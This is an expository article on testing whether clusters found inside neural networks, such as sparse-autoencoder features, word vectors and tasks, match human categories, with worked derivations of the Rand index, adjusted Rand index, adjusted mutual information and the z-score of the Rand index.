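# Testing whether clusters found inside neural networks match human categories: the Rand index and its chance-corrected forms

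## What is compared when clusters inside a network are checked against human categories?

Cluster analysis sorts objects into groups by similarity, without specifying the groups in advance. Researchers use it to look for order in what an artificial neural network has learned. They choose a set of objects inside the network, group them with an algorithm, and check whether the groups match categories people already recognise, such as birds and furniture, or grammar and arithmetic. In interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, a good match would be some reason to think that human vocabulary suits the network's internals. Two common measures of the match are the adjusted Rand index and the z-score of the Rand index. Each reduces two groupings of the same items to a single number, whose meaning depends heavily on how the researcher arrived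 at the groupings.

### Activations, neurons and learned features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for an input are the layer's activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate list of activations for every token at every layer.

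Reading concepts off single neurons mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the likely cause as superposition, in which a network holds more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons.

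A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this packing. Its encoder turns an activation vector $z$ of $d$ numbers into a much longer list $h(z)$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{z}$. Training minimises

$$L(z) = \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h(z) \rVert_1 .$$

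The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths, so it penalises explanations that need many active features. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, and a higher value gives fewer active features and worse reconstructions. The learned directions are the SAE features. One SAE analysed in *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) had about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 were active at a time.

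Nothing in the formula refers to concepts. People attach a meaning to a feature afterwards, usually by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and summarising what they have in common. The method also assumes, as Li and colleagues spell out, that networks compute features, that each feature is a single direction, that features combine by addition, and that only a few are active at once. Where these assumptions fail, clusters of SAE features may describe the autoencoder better than the model being studied.

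### What gets clustered

SAE features are one kind of item that can be clustered. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model, and recorded which features fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They treated features that often fired in the same blocks as similar.

Other studies cluster words or texts, representing each one by the model's activations. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, extracted vectors for 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", from more than 40 language models. They used both the fixed vector that a model stores for each token and the activations in deeper layers when the word appears in a prompt. The two approaches can be combined. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares words by the overlap of their active SAE features, so the items are still words and only the measure of similarity has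 changed.

Tasks can be items too. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used 46 tasks, including addition, subject-verb agreement and inferring a person's emotion from a short description. For each task they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the correct answer, kept the top 0.1% of neurons, and measured how much these sets overlapped between tasks. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) clusters individual prompts rather than whole tasks, grouping them by the circuit, or set of components, that produces the model's answer.

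The meaning of a match depends on what is clustered. A match can be evidence about how a model represents vocabulary, if the items are words, or about which mechanisms it shares between tasks, if the items are tasks. The number of items also ranges from 46 to about 16,000, which greatly affects the statistics.

### From similarities to a partition

A partition divides a set of items into groups so that each item belongs to exactly one. Four algorithms produce most of the partitions in this literature.

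K-means needs the number of clusters, K, in advance. It places K centres among the data points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result can depend on where the centres start.

Spectral clustering needs only pairwise similarities. As described in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), the method first builds a graph that links similar items, with a weight on each link. It then computes the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains the link weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of each item's total link weight. The first $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ give each item $k$ new coordinates, and k-means clusters the items using those coordinates. If the graph consists of $k$ disconnected pieces, all the items in a piece have the same coordinates, which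 makes the k-means step trivial. Real graphs are messier, and von Luxburg warns that the clusters can be quite sensitive to how the graph is built.

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. The mergers form a tree, called a dendrogram, which can be cut at some height to give a partition. The researcher has to choose a rule for measuring the distance between clusters. Average linkage, for example, uses the mean distance over all pairs with one item in each cluster. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) notes that the clusters depend heavily on both this rule and the underlying measure of dissimilarity. *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011) describes the procedure as greedy. It takes the best merger available at each step, and an early mistake stays in the tree.

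*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain algorithm, which looks for communities in a network by trying to maximise modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if links were placed at random while each node kept its number of links. The algorithm moves single nodes between neighbouring groups as long as modularity rises, then collapses each group into one node and starts again. This procedure determines the number of communities, but different runs can produce different partitions. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) applied Louvain to graphs of neurons with correlated activations, running it 100 times with different random seeds and keeping the partition with the highest modularity.

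Two researchers with the same network can easily arrive at different clusters, partly because they may measure similarity differently. Li and colleagues tried five measures of how often two features fire together, plus the cosine similarity (the closeness in angle) of the features' directions. The partitions differed, although all five co-firing measures produced a group for code and mathematics. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) represented each feature of an SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by a graph of the tokens that occur together around its strong activations. Clustering those graphs revealed families, such as punctuation-heavy patterns and code-like templates, that clustering on cosine similarity missed.

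The number of clusters must also be chosen. Von Luxburg describes the eigengap heuristic, which picks $k$ where the Laplacian's eigenvalues jump. It works when clusters are well separated but gives ambiguous answers otherwise. Studies that already have a human grouping often use its number of categories instead. Shani and colleagues set K to the number of human categories, and Han and colleagues cut their tree into four clusters because they had four cognitive domains. This convention is sensible, but it gives the algorithm one fact about the human grouping against which its clusters are then checked.

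*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) argues that the correct clustering depends on the researcher's purpose, and *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) treats each method as having its own implicit definition of a cluster. Hennig gives the example of sex, which is a meaningful way to divide human beings, even though men and women may not differ at all in their answers to a given attitude survey. Similarly, a poor match with human categories doesn't show that a network lacks the distinction, because the chosen similarity measure may not pick it up.

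### Where the human categories come from

The reference partition groups the items by human-assigned category. Its sources vary a lot in how independent they are of what is being tested.

Psychology norms are probably the most independent source of human categories. Shani and colleagues took their items from experiments by Eleanor Rosch in the 1970s and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978, which together supply 34 categories. In these experiments, people rated how good an example of a category each item was. WordNet is a database of English that arranges word meanings by "is a kind of" relations, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with WordNet nouns. Both cover far more categories, but researchers must choose which level to use, since a dog is also a mammal and an animal.

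Dataset labels record where a text came from or which task a prompt belongs to. Researchers often use them only to interpret clusters after forming them. Li and colleagues named their feature groups by checking which types of document activated them most, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* adds task labels once the clustering is complete. Few tests compare SAE features with a known hierarchy, and Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that these tests typically use small synthetic datasets.

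Cognitive domains come from neuroscience. Han and colleagues sorted their tasks into language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9), each tied to a network of regions in the human brain. Many of these tasks have not been tested against brain recordings, so the reference partition is partly theoretical, and Han and colleagues call their assignments well-motivated hypotheses.

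The last source is another language model. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from THINGSplus, a human-curated set of 1,448 concepts in 53 categories. They linked a concept to an SAE feature when the concept's text was similar enough to a short explanation of the feature written by a language model. They acknowledge that all later results depend on the quality of these explanations. The comparison may also be partly circular, since a match could reflect the way the language model tends to describe things. A THINGSplus concept can also belong to several categories, which a partition doesn't allow.

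### The contingency table

The Rand index and related indices use only the contingency table of the two partitions, in which cell $n_{ij}$ counts the items in both cluster $i$ and human category $j$. Suppose an algorithm sorts ten words into three clusters. The first holds robin, sparrow and owl; the second holds penguin, apple, plum and cherry; the third holds chair, table and sofa.

| | Bird | Fruit | Furniture | Total |
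|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

In a perfect match, every row and every column would have exactly one non-zero cell. The penguin prevents that here because it was clustered apart from the other birds. The clusters are numbered arbitrarily, so the order of the rows doesn't matter, and the table need not be square. The Rand index summarizes such a table by counting the pairs of items that both partitions group together or both separate. The table already omits a lot of information, such as how close the penguin came to being clustered with the other birds and how much more typical a bird people find a robin than a penguin.

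### Why a plot is not a test

Many papers present clusters as a coloured two-dimensional map, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. These methods place points on a plane so that neighbours in the original space tend to stay neighbours. Activation vectors can have thousands of dimensions, and reducing them to two loses a good deal of information.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, measured the problem with the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means wide separation and 0 means next to none. They proved that for any dataset with a given grouping, and any fraction $\epsilon$ above zero, there is another dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps but a silhouette score $\epsilon$ times the original. This is because adding a constant to every squared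 distance between points leaves the t-SNE output unchanged, and a large enough constant makes all the distances nearly equal. A perfectly clustered picture can therefore come from data with almost no clusters. The second dataset keeps the original ranking of near and far neighbours, so the picture still reflects something real about the data, but a viewer can't tell from it how strong the separation was.

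High-dimensional data are especially prone to this. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are all roughly the same distance apart, and *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) describes how a common t-SNE setting magnifies the small differences that remain. Yan and colleagues show that UMAP also distorts the closeness of two SAE features for "music album" that are nearest neighbours in the original space.

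Even a faithful map would lack a standard of comparison, because the eye has no estimate of how much agreement chance alone would produce. Li and colleagues drew t-SNE maps and then ran a proper test. They measured the agreement between clusters of features that fire together and clusters of features that point in similar directions, shuffled the labels of one partition many times, and found the real agreement 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results. (Both partitions came from inside the network, so this was not yet a comparison with human categories.)

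### Association, strength and use

That figure of 954 shows only whether any association exists. It doesn't measure how strong the association is, because with thousands of items even slight agreement lies far outside what shuffling produces. Neither the existence nor the strength of an association shows whether the grouping affects what the model does.

Han and colleagues report evidence on all three points. Their clusters of tasks agreed with the four cognitive domains more than expected by chance (p < 0.0001). The adjusted Rand index, on which chance agreement averages 0 and identical partitions score 1, was 0.78, which is strong agreement but well short of a perfect match. To test whether the model uses these groupings, they overwrote the activations of the neurons most important for one task while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks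 shared a domain and by 2.5% when they did not.

The intervention is needed because a high score can reflect vocabulary alone. Physical reasoning tasks mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings, so a model that only tracked vocabulary might group the tasks in much the same way. The ablation result makes this less of a concern, but it supports the human domains more directly than the clusters. Han and colleagues sorted their pairs of tasks by domain label, so the contrast between 25.9% and 2.5% would be the same without any clustering.

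## How does pair counting measure agreement, and what does the adjusted Rand index correct?

Pair counting compares clusters with human categories without matching one to the other. For every pair of items, the researcher notes whether each partition puts the two together or apart, which has the same meaning in both partitions. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so comparing labels directly, such as "cluster 1" with the category "code", would require first matching each cluster to the category it fits best. This is difficult when the numbers and sizes of the groups differ a lot, as Red, Kelsic and colleagues (2011) point out in *Comparing Community Structure to Characteristics in Online Collegiate Social Networks*.

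Suppose an algorithm sorts twelve SAE features into clusters of 6, 3 and 3. A person reads the passages that activate each feature, then labels four features as code, four as law and four as medicine.

| | Code | Law | Medicine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

Clusters 2 and 3 are pure. Cluster 1 holds all the code features plus two strays, one from law and one from medicine.

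### The four pair counts and the Rand index

A set of $n$ items contains $M = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so twelve features make 66. In the same way, a group of $a$ items contains $\binom{a}{2} = a(a-1)/2$ pairs. Adding these up over the rows, the columns and the cells of the contingency table gives three counts:

$$M_1 = \sum_i \binom{n_{i\cdot}}{2}, \qquad M_2 = \sum_j \binom{n_{\cdot j}}{2}, \qquad w = \sum_{i,j} \binom{n_{ij}}{2},$$

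where $n_{i\cdot}$ is the size of cluster $i$ and $n_{\cdot j}$ the size of category $j$. Here $M_1 = 15 + 3 + 3 = 21$ pairs share a cluster, $M_2 = 6 + 6 + 6 = 18$ pairs share a label, and $w = 6 + 3 + 3 = 12$ pairs share both. Subtraction supplies the rest.

| | Same label | Different labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Different clusters | 6 | 39 | 45 |
| Total | 18 | 48 | 66 |

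The two strays cause all the disagreement. Of the 9 pairs in the top right, 8 link a stray to a code feature and 1 links the two strays. The 6 pairs in the bottom left link each stray to the three features it should have been grouped with.

The Rand index, which W. M. Rand proposed in 1971, is the share of pairs on which the two partitions agree:

$$R = \frac{w + (M - M_1 - M_2 + w)}{M} = \frac{12 + 39}{66} = 0.773 .$$

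*Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) equivalently describes $R$ as the probability of agreement on a randomly drawn pair. The group sizes determine $M$, $M_1$ and $M_2$, so for given group sizes $R$ depends only on $w$.

### Why the Rand index drifts towards 1

Of the 51 pairs on which the partitions agree, 39 are in different groups in both. Such pairs are weak evidence of a match, since two features can be separated in both partitions simply because there are many groups. The statistician D. L. Wallace regarded these pairs as rather neutral, a remark that Warrens and van der Hoef (2019) discuss in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*.

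The effect is easy to calculate for large, unrelated partitions with $K$ equal groups each. Two random items share a group in one partition with probability of about $1/K$. They are therefore together in both with probability $1/K^2$ and apart in both with probability $(1 - 1/K)^2$, which makes the expected Rand index

$$1 - \frac{2}{K} + \frac{2}{K^2} .$$

The expected Rand index for two unrelated partitions into equal groups is 0.5 with two groups, 0.82 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. With 34 groups, the number of categories in the psychology norms that Shani and colleagues used, it would be about 0.94. Cugmas and Ferligoj (2018), in *Comparing Two Partitions of Non-Equal Sets of Units*, show that if every item in one partition is its own cluster, the index tends to 1 as the other partition also approaches single-item clusters.

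The same compression occurs in real data. Red and colleagues compared friendship groups among Caltech students with the students' residential houses and high schools. The Rand index was similar for the two, at 0.839 for houses and 0.807 for high schools, but the adjusted Rand index was 0.376 for houses and 0.0085 for high schools. According to Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, the main reason researchers mostly use the adjusted form is that the Rand index behaves this way as the number of clusters grows.

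### Deriving the correction for chance

The same raw score can mean weak or strong agreement, depending on how much agreement is expected by chance. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) gives the example of a score of 0.7, which is weak agreement if chance gives 0.6 and strong if chance gives 0.2. Correcting for this means subtracting the chance level, which requires a null model. Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, noted that an earlier correction by Morey and Agresti relied on an incorrect assumption. Hubert and Arabie's version became the standard.

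Their null model is the permutation model, which keeps the clusters fixed and randomly reassigns the twelve labels, one to each feature. There are still four labels each for code, law and medicine, and the clusters still have 6, 3 and 3 members, so $M_1$ and $M_2$ can't change and only $w$ varies.

Its average follows in two steps. Take any two features that share a cluster. After the shuffle, they are equally likely to hold any of the $M$ possible pairs of cards, of which $M_2$ show matching labels. The two features therefore share a label with probability $M_2/M$, here 18/66, or about 0.27. There are $M_1$ pairs that share a cluster, and the expected number that also share a label is the sum of their probabilities:

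$$E[w] = \frac{M_1 M_2}{M} = \frac{21 \times 18}{66} = 5.73 .$$

The pairs aren't independent of one another, because they have features in common, but that doesn't affect the average of a sum. (It does affect the spread around the average.)

Shuffling thus gives 5.73 pairs together in both partitions, compared with the 12 observed. It also gives an expected Rand index of 0.583, so more than half of the original 0.773 was available for nothing. The adjusted Rand index is the observed gain over chance as a fraction of the largest gain allowed:

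$$\text{ARI} = \frac{R - E[R]}{1 - E[R]} = \frac{w - M_1M_2/M}{\tfrac{1}{2}(M_1 + M_2) - M_1M_2/M} .$$

The two forms are equal because $R$ is a linear function of $w$, and the common factor $2/M$ cancels. For the twelve features the result is

$$\frac{12 - 5.73}{19.5 - 5.73} = 0.455 .$$

The term $\tfrac{1}{2}(M_1 + M_2)$ is the value $w$ would need for the Rand index to equal 1. This ceiling is generous, because a pair counts towards $w$ only if it is together in both partitions. $w$ can therefore never exceed the smaller of $M_1$ and $M_2$, which is 18 here, while the ceiling is 19.5. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, describe the effects of other ceilings. If the ceiling were the smaller of $M_1$ and $M_2$, the example would score 0.511, and the index would equal 1 whenever one partition subdivides the other. A third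 possible ceiling is the largest $w$ that the group sizes permit. For clusters of 6, 3 and 3 and labels of 4, 4 and 4, that is 12, which is also the observed value, so the twelve features would score 1 despite the two strays.

### What 1, 0 and negative values mean

Chacón (2019), in *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance and the adjusted Rand index*, shows that 1 − ARI is the number of disagreements divided by the number expected by chance. For the twelve features, the partitions disagree on 15 pairs, whereas shuffling would produce 27.5 disagreements on average. The ARI is therefore 0.455, meaning the clustering has 45.5% fewer disagreements than expected by chance. The share of features in the right place is a different measure and is much higher here, at ten out of twelve.

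An ARI of 1 means that the partitions are identical except for the names of the groups, so splitting a category lowers the score even if no cluster mixes two categories. Suppose a different algorithm divides the same features into six clusters of two, splitting every human category in half. Then $M_1 = 6$ and $w = 6$, and the ARI is 0.421, lower than for the clustering with the strays. Larger SAEs tend to replace one feature with several closely related ones. If a clustering algorithm puts those in separate clusters, the ARI will fall even though the human categories remain intact at a coarser level.

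An ARI of 0 means that agreement equals the average under shuffling. The score is also 0, whatever the labels are, when the clustering is uninformative because the algorithm puts all items into one cluster or each item into its own. In both cases, shuffling never changes $w$.

Negative values mean that fewer pairs are together in both partitions than shuffling would give on average. They are common when the partitions are unrelated, because the scores then average 0 and some fall below it. For the twelve features, scores vary across shuffles with a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a value of −0.1 would not be evidence that the network organises its features against the human categories.

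Strongly negative scores are impossible. An older documentation page for a widely used Python library, scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.adjusted_rand_score*, gives the range as −1 to 1, and so does *Riemannian Optimization on Relaxed Indicator Matrix Manifold* (2025), a machine-learning paper that uses the index. Chacón and Rastrojo (2020), in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*, proved that the true minimum is −1/2. It takes only three items to reach it: one partition groups the first item with the second, and the other groups the second with the third. For partitions with $r$ and $s$ groups, both at least 2, they found the lower bound

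$$\min \text{ARI} = \frac{1}{1 - q}, \qquad q = \frac{(r+s-1)(r+s-2)}{2}\left(\frac{1}{r(r-1)} + \frac{1}{s(s-1)}\right) .$$

When $r = s$, this simplifies to $-r/(3r-2)$, which is −3/7 for three groups each and approaches −1/3 as the number of groups grows. Only sets of exactly $r + s - 1$ items (five for three groups each) reach the bound, and larger sets stay well above it. With the group sizes of the twelve features, the ARI is lowest when every cluster is spread evenly over the labels, which gives $w = 3$ and an ARI of −0.198.

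### Other indices built from the same counts

Researchers have devised many other ways to combine the four pair counts. The Jaccard index leaves out pairs that are apart in both partitions and divides $w$ by the number of pairs that are together in at least one. The Fowlkes–Mallows index, which also leaves out these pairs, is the geometric mean of two proportions that Wallace described: the share of same-cluster pairs that also share a label ($w/M_1$, here 0.571) and the share of same-label pairs that also share a cluster ($w/M_2$, here 0.667). The Dice index is the harmonic mean of the same two proportions. The Γ index is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two partitions when each pair counts as 1 if together and 0 if apart.

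| Index | Formula | With two strays (6, 3, 3) | Pure but split (six clusters of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand | $(M - M_1 - M_2 + 2w)/M$ | 0.773 | 0.818 |
| Jaccard | $w/(M_1 + M_2 - w)$ | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| Fowlkes–Mallows | $w/\sqrt{M_1M_2}$ | 0.617 | 0.577 |
| Dice | $2w/(M_1 + M_2)$ | 0.615 | 0.500 |
| Γ | $(Mw - M_1M_2)/\sqrt{M_1M_2(M-M_1)(M-M_2)}$ | 0.458 | 0.516 |
| ARI | as above | 0.455 | 0.421 |

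The split clusters score higher on Rand and Γ, while the clusters with strays score higher on the other four indices. The mathematics can't settle which clustering is better, because that depends on whether the researcher considers a split category worse than one mixed with strays.

The Jaccard and Fowlkes–Mallows indices avoid the drift towards 1 by ignoring pairs that are apart in both partitions, but Red and colleagues note that these indices are too high when there are only a few groups. For example, two unrelated partitions, each into two large equal groups, have a Fowlkes–Mallows index of about 0.5, because half of all pairs are together in each partition.

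Correction for chance removes some of these differences. Warrens (2008), in *On Similarity Coefficients for 2 × 2 Tables and Correction for Chance*, shows that the simple matching coefficient and the Dice index become identical after correction. On a table of pairs, the simple matching coefficient is the Rand index, and the corrected form of both is the ARI. Each Wallace proportion can also be corrected, which gives 0.411 and 0.511 for the twelve features. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, show that the ARI is the harmonic mean of the two corrected values. Reporting them separately would be more informative than reporting the ARI alone. For the pure but split clustering, they are 1 and 0.267, which shows that each cluster contains only one category but the categories are split across clusters.

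The ARI is also an old statistic in a new setting. Cohen's kappa, which psychologists use to measure agreement between two raters, is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if the raters judged independently. Now treat the clustering and the human labels as two raters who each judge all 66 pairs of features as "together" or "apart". They agree on 51 of them, so $p_o = 0.773$. The expected rate is

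$$p_e = \frac{21}{66}\cdot\frac{18}{66} + \frac{45}{66}\cdot\frac{48}{66} = 0.583,$$

and kappa is 0.455. *On the Equivalence of Cohen's Kappa and the Hubert-Arabie Adjusted Rand Index* (2008) establishes that the two always coincide. The usual standard errors for kappa don't carry over, however. They assume that the judgements are independent, whereas two pairs with a feature in common constrain a third: if A is together with B, and B with C, then A must be together with C.

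### Adjusted mutual information

Many interpretability papers report adjusted mutual information instead of the ARI. It starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain one is about the group of a randomly chosen item. For a clustering $U$ with cluster sizes $n_{i\cdot}$,

$$H(U) = -\sum_i \frac{n_{i\cdot}}{n} \log \frac{n_{i\cdot}}{n},$$

and the entropy $H(V)$ of the human categories has the same form. The mutual information is the amount by which knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its category:

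$$I(U,V) = \sum_{i,j} \frac{n_{ij}}{n} \log \frac{n \, n_{ij}}{n_{i\cdot}\, n_{\cdot j}} .$$

Cells with $n_{ij} = 0$ contribute nothing. If the partitions are independent, $I$ is 0.

For the twelve features, $I = 0.665$ with natural logarithms. As with the Rand index, part of this is due to chance. In a small table some cells will always be fuller than others, so even shuffled labels appear to carry information, on average 0.234 in this case. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, stress that correction is especially important when the items are few compared with the number of clusters. The adjusted form repeats the recipe of the ARI with the same permutation model:

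$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(U,V) - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(U) + H(V)\right) - E[I]} .$$

$E[I]$ has no formula as short as $M_1M_2/M$. Computing it requires going through every value each cell could take and weighting each one by its probability under shuffling. The AMI is 0.516 for the clustering with strays and 0.593 for the pure but split clustering, so the split clustering scores higher on the AMI but not on the ARI.

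Some versions of the AMI divide by the larger of the two entropies (minus $E[I]$) instead of their average. This changes the scores to 0.498 for the clustering with strays and 0.421 for the split one, which reverses their order. A paper that reports "AMI" without naming the version therefore omits a choice that can determine which of two clusterings scores higher.

### Can ARI values be compared across datasets?

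Researchers often treat ARI scores from different clusterings as comparable. According to the scikit-learn page, random labels score close to 0 whatever the number of clusters and samples. *Riemannian Optimization on Relaxed Indicator Matrix Manifold* describes the index as robust to differences in cluster sizes. Cugmas and Ferligoj write that correcting an index for chance makes its values comparable.

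The correction fixes the meaning of 0 and 1 whatever the group sizes, but the distance between them may not mean the same thing in every setting. Meila (2007), in *Comparing clusterings*, examined whether such measures can be compared across experimental conditions. Red and colleagues draw on that work to argue that rescaling by the maximum doesn't guarantee accurate comparisons between settings. If one comparison gives an ARI of 0.1 and another 0.2, they argue, it is not at all clear that the second pair of partitions is more similar.

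The twelve features show how this can happen. Given clusters of 6, 3 and 3, no arrangement of the labels can score above 0.455. If the clusters instead had 4 members each, and one law feature had changed places with one medicine feature, ten of the twelve features would still be in the right place and $w$ would still be 12, but the ARI would be 0.542 and its maximum would be 1. Penalising uneven sizes seems fair when they result from the clustering, since finding a group of six where people see four is arguably an error. The case for it is weaker when the researcher chose the number of clusters by convention, or when two datasets have different reference partitions.

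A more serious problem is that the score for one group of items depends on what else is in the dataset. Meilă calls such measures, including the ARI, non-local. Suppose the researcher adds twelve easily separated punctuation features, and the algorithm puts them all in a cluster of their own. The original twelve features are clustered as before, with the same two strays and the same 15 disagreements. But the expected number of disagreements rises from 27.5 to 118, and the ARI rises from 0.455 to 0.873. A study of SAE features could therefore report a much better match because its sample included a large and obvious category.

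Chacón and Rastrojo use their lower bound to rescale 1 − ARI so that it runs from 0 to 1. This rescaling doesn't help with either problem, because the bound depends only on the numbers of groups, not on their sizes or on how easy the items are to separate. The choice of null model can also change the conclusions. Gates and Ahn (2017) study alternatives to the permutation model in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*.

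The ARI is more reliable for comparisons in which the items and the reference partition stay the same and only the clustering varies, such as k-means against spectral clustering on one set of features. For comparisons between studies, the counts used to compute the score are more useful than the score. An ARI of 0.1 from the twelve features, for example, would be within the usual range for shuffled labels, but a researcher would see this only by dividing the gain over chance by its standard deviation, as z-Rand does.

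## What does the z-score of the Rand index add, and why does it become so large?

The z-score of the Rand index, or z-Rand, expresses the gain over chance in standard deviations:

$$z_R = \frac{w - M_1M_2/M}{\sigma_w} .$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of $w$ under the permutation model. For the twelve SAE features the gain is 12 − 5.73 = 6.27 pairs and $\sigma_w$ is 1.678, so z is 3.74. The ARI divides the same 6.27 pairs by 13.77, the largest gain its formula allows. The two measures differ only in their denominators, and $\sigma_w$ grows more slowly than the ARI's denominator, which grows as the square of the number of items.

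Brennan and Light proposed this z-score in 1974 to compare how two observers sort the same people into categories of their own making. Red and colleagues brought it into network science, using their simplified version of a variance formula that Hubert published in 1977. netneurotools, a Python toolbox for neuroscience, includes a function that computes it.

### How much $w$ varies under shuffling

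Calculating the mean of $w$ required only the chance that one pair of features shares a label. The variance also depends on how pairs affect one another, which we can work out by hand for the twelve features.

$w$ is a sum of 21 terms, one for each pair of features that share a cluster. A term is 1 if the two features also share a label and 0 otherwise. Squaring $w$ therefore gives 21 × 21 = 441 products, one for each ordered combination of two same-cluster pairs. A product is 1 only if both of its terms are 1, and the chance of that depends on how many features the two pairs have in common.

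If the two pairs are identical, the chance that both match is 18/66, as before. If they are adjacent, meaning they share one feature, all three features must have the same label. After the first two match, 2 of the remaining 10 labels are the same as theirs, so the chance is 18/66 × 2/10. If the pairs are disjoint, the first match leaves ten labels in groups of 2, 4 and 4, which contain 13 matching pairs out of 45, so the chance is 18/66 × 13/45.

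| Two same-cluster pairs | Combinations | Chance that both match | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 21 | 0.2727 | 5.7273 |
| Adjacent | 132 | 0.0545 | 7.2000 |
| Disjoint | 288 | 0.0788 | 22.6909 |
| Total | 441 | | 35.6182 |

A cluster of $a$ features contributes $a(a-1)(a-2)$ adjacent combinations, which makes 120 + 6 + 6 = 132. The variance is the mean of $w^2$ minus the square of the mean of $w$:

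$$\sigma_w^2 = 35.6182 - 32.8017 \approx 2.817, \qquad \sigma_w = 1.678 .$$

The formula of Red and colleagues does the same count for any group sizes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma_w^2 = {} & \frac{M}{16} - \frac{(4M_1-2M)^2(4M_2-2M)^2}{256M^2} + \frac{C_1C_2}{16n(n-1)(n-2)} \\
& + \frac{[(4M_1-2M)^2-4C_1-4M]\,[(4M_2-2M)^2-4C_2-4M]}{64n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)},
\end{aligned}$$

$$C_1 = n(n^2-3n-2) - 8(n+1)M_1 + 4\sum_i n_{i\cdot}^3 ,$$

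with $C_2$ defined in the same way from $M_2$ and the category sizes $n_{\cdot j}$. In the example $C_1$ and $C_2$ both happen to be 168, and the formula again gives 2.817. It needs only the group sizes, so a researcher can compute z without doing any shuffling.

### One z-score for four indices

Shuffling leaves $M$, $M_1$ and $M_2$ unchanged, so the Rand index, the ARI, the Fowlkes–Mallows index and Γ each equal a constant times $w$ plus another constant. Subtracting the mean removes the added constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. All four indices therefore have the same z-score, 3.74 in the example, although their raw values range from 0.455 to 0.773.

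The Jaccard index increases nonlinearly with $w$, so its z-score differs from those of the other indices. Over all shuffles of the twelve features, it has a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of 0.063, so the observed value of 0.444 has a z-score of 4.27. Its p-value is the same as for the other indices, because a shuffle that reaches the observed $w$ also reaches the observed Jaccard index. The difference in z-scores can be considerable, as in one comparison by Red and colleagues, where the z-score was 249 for the Jaccard index and 198 for the Rand index.

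The equivalence holds only for fixed group sizes. When two clusterings have different group sizes, the four indices can still rank them differently, and z gives its own ranking. The pure but split clustering, with six clusters of two, has a slightly higher z than the clustering with two strays (3.79 against 3.74) but a lower ARI (0.421 against 0.455).

### Why z grows with the number of items

Suppose a study had ten times as many features in the same proportions, so that every cell of the contingency table was ten times as large. Both $w$ and its expected value count pairs, so the difference between them would be about a hundred times as large. The standard deviation of $w$ would also grow, but more slowly.

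The z-score of an ordinary mean grows with the square root of the sample size, so doubling z takes four times as many measurements. The Rand index compares pairs of items, and $n$ items form about $n^2/2$ pairs. If these comparisons were uncorrelated, z would grow with the square root of the number of pairs, and so in proportion to $n$. Four times as many items would then make z four times as large.

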